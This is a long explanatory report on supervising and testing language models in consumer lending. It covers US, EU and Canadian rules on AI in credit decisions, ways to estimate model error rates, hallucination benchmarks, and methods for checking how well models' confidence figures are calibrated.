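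The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that examiners can raise concerns about an AI system, but a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, has had to meet a stricter standard since 2 November 2026. The standard requires an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A bank that has no written purpose for its model has departed from the framework, but that alone does not justify a formal finding. Examiners have firmer grounds if the model's error leads the bank to break a binding rule.

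### The four illustrative tiers

The OCC sorts uses of AI into four tiers. The table condenses the version that Crowell & Moring reproduce and keeps the examples closest to lending.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision while a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an AI agent sends to customers |
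| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools |

Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from, such as an outside vendor). The one-page record already covers most of these, and a lender could add a line each for data and vendor. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC gives no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Two examiners could therefore put the same tool in different tiers. The article also notes that a bank generally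 remains accountable for its use of a system it buys from a vendor.

Automatic credit decisions clearly belong in Tier 1 and assisted underwriting in Tier 2. Internal drafting belongs in Tier 4 only if the drafts contain no customer or financial data, so a draft memo about a named applicant is closer to the Tier 3 summaries.

Document reading is harder to place because it is not among the published examples. If a person approves each figure before anyone uses it, document reading mostly fits the Tier 3 profile, except that the profile specifies data of limited sensitivity, and payslips and bank statements are sensitive. If underwriters normally accept the figure without checking it, the figure weighs heavily in the decision and Tier 2 fits better. The invented lender's check should go in Tier 1 if a "no" automatically ends the application.

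A tier applies to a defined purpose, and staff can start using the model for something else without noticing. Suppose an officer starts asking the income model whether an applicant's job looks secure. The answers may be sensible, but nobody has tested the model on that question. Under the framework, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable".

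### False statements about fees and rates

A lender that classified only its credit decisions would overlook the chatbot on its website. If a customer asks whether there is a charge for repaying a loan early, the chatbot might say there is none when the contract sets one. The customer may then sign the contract or repay the loan because of this answer, even though it isn't a credit decision.

According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC treats hallucinations "concerning fees, rates, account status, or policies" as a consumer compliance matter, because AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. A materially inaccurate statement to a customer may break the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices, even if a model produced it and no employee saw it.

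The OCC suggests limiting what the system may state automatically, requiring verification where the impact is higher, and correcting mistakes promptly. For the early repayment charge, the simplest safeguard is to have the software copy the amount from the product terms, so the model never has to produce it. If the chatbot has already made false statements, the OCC suggests that the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that it has put things right. The bank can do this only if it has kept the chatbot's messages.

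### The reasons for a refusal

Unlike the OCC's framework, Regulation B is binding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes it to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Congress extended the Act in 1976 partly so that refused applicants could learn something useful. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples of reasons for refusal, such as a recent change of employment or a short time living in the area.

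Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of its decision. If an adverse action notice tells the applicant only that they have a right to the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 days to answer. The lender must state its principal reasons specifically. It can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required credit score. If the applicant is a business with revenue above $1 million, the lender must give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing.

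The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If one factor causes an automatic refusal, the notice must name that factor. The invented lender automatically refuses applicants below its minimum income, so its notice to them would have to name income.

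The duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal is harder to meet when a language model reads the whole file and recommends the refusal. For a scoring system, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the factors in the score. For a judgmental system, in which a person decides, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed. A language model has no list of scored factors, and it isn't a person. The general duty of accuracy still applies, but the lender can't learn from either rule how to meet it.

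A lender can mostly avoid the problem by using the model only to supply facts. If the model extracts the pay figure and a fixed rule compares it with $3,000, the reason for a refusal is known before anyone writes the notice. If the model itself decides, the notice is accurate only if the model's stated reason is the real one, which the lender has to test separately.

A lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if the file contains too little information for a decision. If the lender needs three payslips to decide and the applicant has sent two, the lender can refuse on that ground or send a written notice listing what is missing and setting a reasonable deadline. If the applicant did send the third payslip but the model overlooks it, the model can put a false reason in the notice, even though asking for more information looks cautious.

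CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew two circulars on credit notices on 12 May 2025. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the notice duties applied to creditors that used complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the proper use of the sample notice forms. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), an advocacy organisation, points out that the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. Lenders therefore still have the notice duties that the circulars explained.

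The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes three major changes, which took effect on 21 July. The CFPB no longer accepts that the Act covers disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but it kept the duty to give specific reasons.

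### Fixed categories in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud (Annex III). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

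The credit-scoring category covers only individuals, so a system that only checks companies against a corporate lending policy, as the Erste Bank prototype does, would fall outside it. The Act also exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Copying a pay figure from a payslip into a database probably qualifies, but judging whether the applicant earns enough is closer to evaluating creditworthiness. The exemption also never applies to profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

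European consumers get some protection earlier, through Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit. National laws under the directive apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand that a person be involved. This includes the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their own view, and ask for a review of the decision. Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the reasons but not to a review by a person.

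The EU's rules on automated decisions may still apply to a lending decision that an employee signs. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a language model whose recommendations underwriters nearly always follow.

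### A single guideline in Canada

Unlike the US agencies, Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, kept AI within its guidance on model risk. Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective 1 May 2027, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. A bank would list the language model that reads payslips and the scoring model that uses the result in one inventory, rate the risk of each and adjust its controls accordingly.

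Like the OCC's framework, the Canadian guideline leaves much to the bank's judgment and scales controls to risk. But it states what the supervisor expects of institutions, while the OCC addresses its examiners and tells banks that it expects nothing new. The Canadian approach has a practical advantage for the two-model loan decision, because one set of expectations covers both the wrong income figure and the score that depends on it.

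### Whether light guidance is enough

US regulators defend lighter guidance mainly as a way to reduce costs that do little for safety. In its April news release, the OCC (2026) linked the new guidance to its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden and focus inspections on risk. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. Supporters can also point out that the 2011 guidance suited statistical models with stable behavior, and that detailed rules for language models could become outdated within a year.

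American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece written before the November framework, accepts that the old guidance suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that were confidently wrong on a large scale, with too little independent challenge. It also argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, even if no guidance defines an adequate answer.

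The November framework partly meets this objection, since banks can now see what examiners may ask about. It may also influence banks more than its legal status suggests. Steptoe and the *National Law Review* article both stress that the framework is not binding, but still recommend that banks prepare records of testing, limits and human review. Critics can reply that even if careful banks follow this advice, careless ones can ignore it until something goes wrong.

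The disagreement is largely about whether enforcing existing law after a failure is enough. That works reasonably well for a false statement about a fee, because the customer has the message and will probably complain when the charge appears. It works less well for a wrong refusal, because the applicant may never discover the mistake, so the case for requiring tests in advance is stronger there.

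Relying on existing law also limits protection to what that law covers. A model might misread the payslips of one ethnic group more often because their employers use an unusual format. Under the CFPB's new position, this would not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule, and the NCLC reports a pending lawsuit to overturn it. To find out whether its own model misreads one group's payslips more often, a lender has to check a sample of refused applications by hand.

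## Measuring how often the model is wrong

The invented lender's model scored 96% on 500 files. Whether that score predicts next year's mistakes depends on which files staff chose, how they decided the right answers and how many files they tested. Published scores can help a lender decide which models to try, but they can't replace such a test because they come from other people's questions and documents.

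### Files and right answers

Software should pick the test files at random from the lender's own recent applications, because staff who choose by hand tend to pick tidy ones. The test should include applications that the lender refused or the applicant withdrew, since many of the awkward files are among them. It should use the same model version, instructions and document scans as daily work. It should exclude any file that staff have already used to improve the instructions, because the instructions now partly fit that file.

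Two people then work out the right answer for each file separately, without seeing the model's output, and a third settles any disagreement. At $25 a reading, two readings of 500 files cost $25,000, far less than the $400,000 a year that the errors may cost. Disagreements are worth recording. If two experienced underwriters differ on whether overtime counts as income, the rule is unclear, and staff should count the file under uncertainty instead of error.

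A single total of wrong answers gives no clue to what went wrong, so staff should count four kinds of error separately.

| Kind of error | Example from the income check | How staff find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The output mentions a yearly bonus that appears nowhere in the file | Look for each stated fact in the file |
| Misread figure | The output gives $3,600, the pay before tax, as the pay after tax | Compare each figure with the payslip |
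| Omission | The output doesn't mention that the third payslip is missing | List in advance what the output must mention |
| Wrong conclusion | The output gives $2,850 correctly and still answers "yes" | Apply the rule to the model's own figures |

A model can misread a figure and still give the right answer. Suppose the question is whether an applicant earns enough to qualify, and $3,100 after tax is enough. If the model reports $3,600, its "yes" is still correct, and a test that scores only the yes or no misses the mistake. The same $500 error will produce a wrong answer for someone who earns $2,900, if that is too little to qualify.

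Staff should also count wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers separately. Suppose the model answered "no" on 100 of the 500 files, and 12 of its 20 errors were among them. The error rate is then 2% for "yes" answers and 12% for "no" answers. A refused applicant therefore faces a 12% chance that the model's answer was wrong, although the overall error rate is 4%.

### What 20 errors in 500 files can establish

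Another 500 files from the same stream would probably not contain exactly 20 errors. A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small error rates, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate p in n files, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the lender repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

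With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%, or 260 to 610 wrong files in 10,000. At $1,000 each, these errors would cost between $260,000 and $610,000 a year. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the $250,000 it would cost to have people check every file.

Testing four times as many files roughly halves the width of the interval. With 80 errors in 2,000 files, it runs from 3.2% to 5.0%. A rate based on fewer errors is less certain relative to its size. If 5 of the 20 errors are wrong conclusions, their rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%.

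A model that makes no errors on 300 test files could still have an error rate of about 1%, or 100 wrong files a year. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct files in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. More generally, the highest plausible error rate after n files without an error is about 3/n, so the lender would need about 3,000 files without an error to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

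All of these figures apply to next year's files only if those files resemble the sample. A new payslip format, or a marketing campaign that attracts more self-employed applicants, can move the error rate outside the interval.

### Rare and hard files

Suppose 5% of applicants, such as seasonal workers, have irregular pay. A random sample of 500 files would contain about 25 of them. If the model were wrong on 6, the interval for this group's error rate would run from 11% to 43%, which is too wide to be very useful.

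The lender can instead test 300 ordinary files and 200 irregular ones, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Say the model is wrong on 9 of the ordinary files and 46 of the irregular ones.

| Group | Share of applications | Errors in the test | Error rate | Expected errors in 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 95% | 9 of 300 | 3% | 285 |
| Irregular pay | 5% | 46 of 200 | 23% | 115 |

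The sample contains 55 errors in 500 files, or 11%, which would badly overstate the overall error rate. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of applications gives 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 23% = 4%, the same as before. This estimate is slightly less precise than one from a purely random sample, but the interval for irregular pay narrows to between 18% and 29%. The lender also learns that a twentieth of its files account for more than a quarter of the errors.

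Staff must define the groups by a feature they can see before the model answers, such as the type of employment. They can't weight a group defined as "files that were difficult for the model", because nobody knows what share of next year's applications will fall into it.

### Right, wrong and declined

Like SimpleQA, some newer tests of factual knowledge count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short, difficult questions in fields such as business, law and health. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The model gets no documents or search tool, and it is told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. When a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that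 the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a unattempted answers, the test has three main measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right, so a model can have both the highest accuracy and a high hallucination rate. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions.

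Accuracy has risen much since then, but the pattern has continued. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and had a hallucination rate of 88%. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model it had measured. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

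| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 9.0% |

Fable 5.1, the newer model, gained 1.8 points in right answers and 1.8 points in wrong ones. Its net score is the same as the older model's because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. For the invented lender, however, a wrong answer costs as much as 40 checks by a person. On 100 questions, Fable 5.1's extra wrong answers would cost the lender $1,800, while its fewer abstentions would save about $90.

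Updating to a better model can therefore make things worse for a user who relies on it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In another case, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

A model can have high accuracy without guessing often. At the start of November 2026, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions. It answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Based on how these measures are defined, Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on about 22%.

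A low hallucination rate is not enough either. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

These results are more relevant to a file with a missing payslip than to a complete one. Even with such a file, a lender should be cautious, because Jackson and colleagues warn that their reliability groupings may not apply to other questions. The lender can test how the model handles missing payslips by removing a payslip from 100 complete files and counting how often the model still answers "yes" or "no".

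### Filings, long documents and whole tasks

FinanceBench, an early test from 2023, gave several models 150 questions about company filings, and the answers were checked by hand. GPT-4-Turbo, which could search the filings, answered wrongly or declined to answer on 81% of the questions. The models are long out of date, and the 81% combines wrong answers with abstentions, which would have very different consequences for a lender.

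A more recent test, GDP.pdf by Surge AI, is closer to reading a thick loan file. Its 100 tasks are based on 4,592 pages of professional documents from ten fields, and the documents include tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 33.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

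The models could get these scores even if most of what they wrote was right. A task has about 13 criteria on average. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 in 34% of tasks. Similarly, a credit memo can contain mostly correct figures and still have an error. If a loan officer can use a memo only when every figure is right, the lender should count fully correct memos as well as correct figures.

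According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each of the 100 GDP.pdf tasks five times. Those 500 attempts provide less information than 500 different tasks would, because a model that fails on a document once will often fail on it again. A lead of five points on 100 documents is weak evidence that one model reads better than another. Similarly, a lender that tests a model on ten payslips from each of 50 applicants learns less than it would from 500 payslips from different applicants.

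Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks. A model gets credit for a task only if all five of its attempts are right. A model that was right 90% of the time on every task, with independent attempts, would earn credit on about 59% of them. For legal work, the company gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A lender could score credit memos the same way, since one invented guarantee can matter more than the quality of the rest of the memo.

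### Being able to do a task and doing it dependably

A model that can do a task may still fail at it too often for a lender. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is called the model's 50% time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put it at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. The model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that took people about 15 minutes or less.

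METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50% success and 4 to 1 at 80%, so tasks a quarter as long had four times the odds of success. If the same relation held further along the curve, tasks would have to be as short as two and a half minutes for 96% success (odds of 24 to 1) and about 36 seconds for 99%.

Those last two figures are unreliable because they extend the curve far beyond the 80% point, and real failures at that level may have other causes, such as badly written tasks. Newer models can also manage much longer tasks. But the calculation shows why a long horizon is little evidence that a model can do an income check that must be right 99 times in 100, and why a lender has to measure performance at the success rate it needs.

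### Predicting default from tables

A lender considering a language model to predict which borrowers will default has to compare it with established methods. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about the borrower to estimate the probability of default. Gradient boosting, commonly in the form of XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods learn directly from the lender's past loans.

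*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that language models typically do worse than these methods on data already arranged in tables. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but write in their own names. They rely on three comparisons from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may have narrowed the difference. Golec and AlabdulJalil's review cites one of the three, by Babaei and Giudici, as evidence that GPT models succeed at credit scoring when there is little data. The two descriptions are compatible because a language model's general knowledge about borrowers helps a lender with 50 past loans, while a lender with 50,000 can learn which borrowers tend to repay from its own records.

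Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison. If 3% of borrowers default, a program that always predicts repayment is right 97% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Researchers therefore often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three borrowers who repaid have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5.

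To compare the methods fairly, the lender should give each the same information, fit the conventional model on older loans and test both on later ones. The lender knows the outcome only for loans it granted, so it can't test either method on the people it refused.

A test without known outcomes can't measure how accurately a model predicts. Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was associated with either Black or White Americans. The software restricted the models' answers to "approve" or "deny". This design suits their study of racial bias, and they also checked whether approvals rose with the credit score. Even if approvals do rise, the test can't show whether the approved applicants would have repaid, because invented applicants have no repayment records.

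Language models may be more useful in credit scoring when they turn text into facts that a conventional model can use. Golec and AlabdulJalil describe such a system, which combines language models with XGBoost. A lender can test the benefit by running the conventional model on the same loans with and without the extracted facts. If the AUC does not rise, extracting them has only added cost and a new source of error.

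### When the test itself is wrong

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the questions and answers of a public test. Public credit datasets are vulnerable because they have been online for years with the outcomes attached, so a language model could score well by reproducing memorized outcomes. The lender's own recent files are much safer to test on, provided nobody has published them or used them to train the model.

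Testers can check for contamination by comparing models' scores on public questions with their scores on similar questions kept secret. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on the revised AA-Omniscience and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. That is good evidence that publishing the questions had not inflated scores by then, though it can't rule out that models had been trained on the sources behind both sets. Tests also become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master some tests in months, though the tests were meant to stay hard for years. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

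The answer key can be wrong too. Suppose staff made mistakes on 5 of the 500 files and the model was right on all 5. The test then counts 20 errors (4%) when there are only 15 (3%). Rechecking the 20 disputed files would reveal this, but not the files where staff and the model made the same mistake, such as using the pre-tax figure. Staff should therefore also recheck some of the 480 files on which they agreed with the model. If they recheck 100 and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the 480, or 14 files, could still contain a shared mistake.

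Sometimes it isn't clear which model a test has measured. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests from one Claude model to another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one including the other model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Lenders should test the whole service as they will use it and record which model handled each loan file.

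Many testers use another language model to grade longer answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models. A grader may favor answers from its own model family, so Artificial Analysis now divides the grading in some tests among three models from different developers. Changing graders can also change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise when it upgraded its graders in August 2026.

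A small weakness in the grader matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 5% of right answers as wrong. On the lender's 500 files it would catch 18 of the 20 real errors and add 24 false ones, for a reported error rate of 8.4%. If people have measured both of the grader's rates on a sample, the lender can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

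Here the corrected rate is (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 4%. The correction is only as accurate as the two measured rates. The lender doesn't need a grader for the income check, because ordinary software can compare the model's "yes" or "no" and the pay figure with the answers staff wrote down. A lender needs a grader mainly for credit memos, where two correct texts can use different words.

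## Getting a confidence figure and checking it

The invented lender's test shows that about 4% of the model's answers are wrong, but not which ones. If every answer came with a confidence figure, and the wrong answers mostly had low figures, staff could check only the files with low figures. The four common ways to get such a figure are to ask the model for one, to read the probabilities that the network gave to its answer, to run the same file several times and see how far the answers agree, and to train a separate classifier on the network's internal activity. Whichever they choose, staff have to test the figures on files whose right answers they already know.

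### The lender's confidence table

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Suppose staff extend the instructions so that the model follows each "yes" or "no" with the probability that the answer is right. Across the 500 test files, it gives only two different figures.

| Stated confidence | Files | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 388 | 12 | 97% |
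| 90% | 100 | 92 | 8 | 92% |
| All files | 500 | 480 | 20 | 96% |

A calibration curve plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the figures are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The lender's 99% group lies slightly below it, which means overconfidence, and the 90% group lies slightly above.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. With n_b of the n answers in group b,

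ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|.

For the lender, this is 0.8 × |0.97 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.92 − 0.90| = 0.02.

The average difference is only two points, but 12 of the 20 errors are in the group marked 99%. If that figure were accurate, we would expect about 4 errors in the group's 400 files. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, since the Wilson interval for the group's error rate runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, which is above the implied 1%. ECE counts a drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% the same as a drop from 60% to 58%, although the first triples the number of errors and the second raises it by 5%.

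ECE also depends on how testers group the answers. If staff put all 500 files in one group, the average confidence is 97.2% and the accuracy is 96%, so ECE falls to 0.012. Overconfidence on some files then partly cancels underconfidence on others. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, which is a common choice.

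The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 99% confidence adds almost nothing to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.98. The lender's score is 0.0384. Giving every file the overall accuracy, 96%, as its confidence would produce exactly the same score, so by this measure the model's figures are no better than that single number.

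AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the confidence figures rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the same measure as the AUC in the comparison of default predictions, but each pair is a right and a wrong answer instead of a borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. It equals the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher figure, with ties counted as half. In the lender's table, the right answer has the higher figure in 32% of pairs and ties in 56%, so the AUROC is 0.60. Perfect ranking would give 1.

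### Calibration without ranking, and the reverse

Well-calibrated confidence figures can be useless for finding errors, and badly calibrated ones can identify every error. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The table applies that example and three others to the lender's 500 answers.

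| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on every file | 0 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 99% on 400 files, 90% on 100 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.60 |
| The same groups, relabelled 97% and 92% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.60 |
| 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.128 | 0.035 | 1.00 |

The last set has by far the worst ECE, but staff using it would find all 20 errors by checking 20 files. If every file had a confidence figure of 96%, they would have no reason to check one file before another.

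Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. If staff relabel each of the lender's two groups with its observed accuracy, ECE on these files drops to zero. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the files hasn't changed. Staff should test the new labels on fresh files, because the labels were fitted to the original 500. They should also check calibration separately for different groups of applicants. In the lender's test of irregular pay, the model was wrong on 23% of files, so a confidence figure of 96% could be correct on average but much too high for seasonal workers.

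Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability each model gave its chosen letter as its confidence. Most were overconfident, and there was no sign that more accurate models were better calibrated. But more accurate models were better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC, which measures this ability. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an AUROC of 0.86. These models are now old, but the result suggests that overconfident probabilities can still help a lender decide which files to check.

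### Token probabilities

For the income check, the probability the network gave to "yes" or "no" is the confidence figure that takes the least extra computation, because the network already computes a probability for every token. To use it, staff need a service that returns these probabilities, and the answer must depend on a single token.

With longer answers, a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated figures from large base models when the question listed the possible answers as (A), (B) and so on, and the model only had to choose a letter. They would not expect good calibration without the list, because the model would divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one lettered option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

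*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) handles longer answers by fixing in advance which phrases mean the same thing and adding their probabilities. In a medical example, one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

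Dixon compared such grouped probabilities with the percentages that the same model printed on request. The model had to classify 200 short market commentaries, compiled from Federal Reserve data, as favoring risk-taking, discouraging it, mixed or unclear. The grouped probabilities pointed to the right class for 177 commentaries, compared with 163 for the printed percentages, and also had the better Brier score. The advantage of seven percentage points in accuracy has a 95% interval from about 1 to 13, so it is real, but its size is uncertain.

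A second experiment used invented cases whose correct probabilities were known exactly. The spread of the model's phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty until Dixon calibrated them on 240 cases. After calibration, they came close to the correct probabilities on new cases. The order of the evidence still affected the results. Both models in this experiment, GPT-4.1-mini and a predecessor from 2024, are small and dated. The study supports lenders using token probabilities where they are available, after calibrating them on their own files.

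The P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues also uses token probabilities, but takes them from a second question. It shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence figure. This works for answers of any length. Judging answers this way was harder for models than choosing among listed options, partly because they tended to rate their own answers too favorably, but results improved when the prompt also included several alternative answers.

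### Stated confidence

Staff can get any model to state its confidence by adding a line to the prompt. But the figure is generated text, and training may have made some numbers likely whatever is in the file. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

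In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether language models can put known probabilities into suitable words. They generated 100 predictions that differed in how likely an event was and how precise the prediction was. Each model received 100 sample values from a prediction and picked one of seven terms for the likelihood, such as "very unlikely", and one of seven for the certainty, such as "highly certain". They tested nine models in six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, and ran each prompt ten times.

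OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the same terms every time, for a perfect consistency score of 1.0. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Giving the exact parameters of each prediction instead of sample values did not help.

This study uses an unusual measure of calibration. It counts how often a stronger term went with a higher value, so it is closer to AUROC than to ECE, and the score falls if a model never uses some of the terms. Under one of the study's two penalties, a model that ordered every prediction correctly but used only two of the seven certainty terms would score 0.36. The low certainty scores may therefore be due to models using few terms as much as to their ordering predictions wrongly. GPT-5.4's score also rises to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measure certainty by the variance of each prediction.

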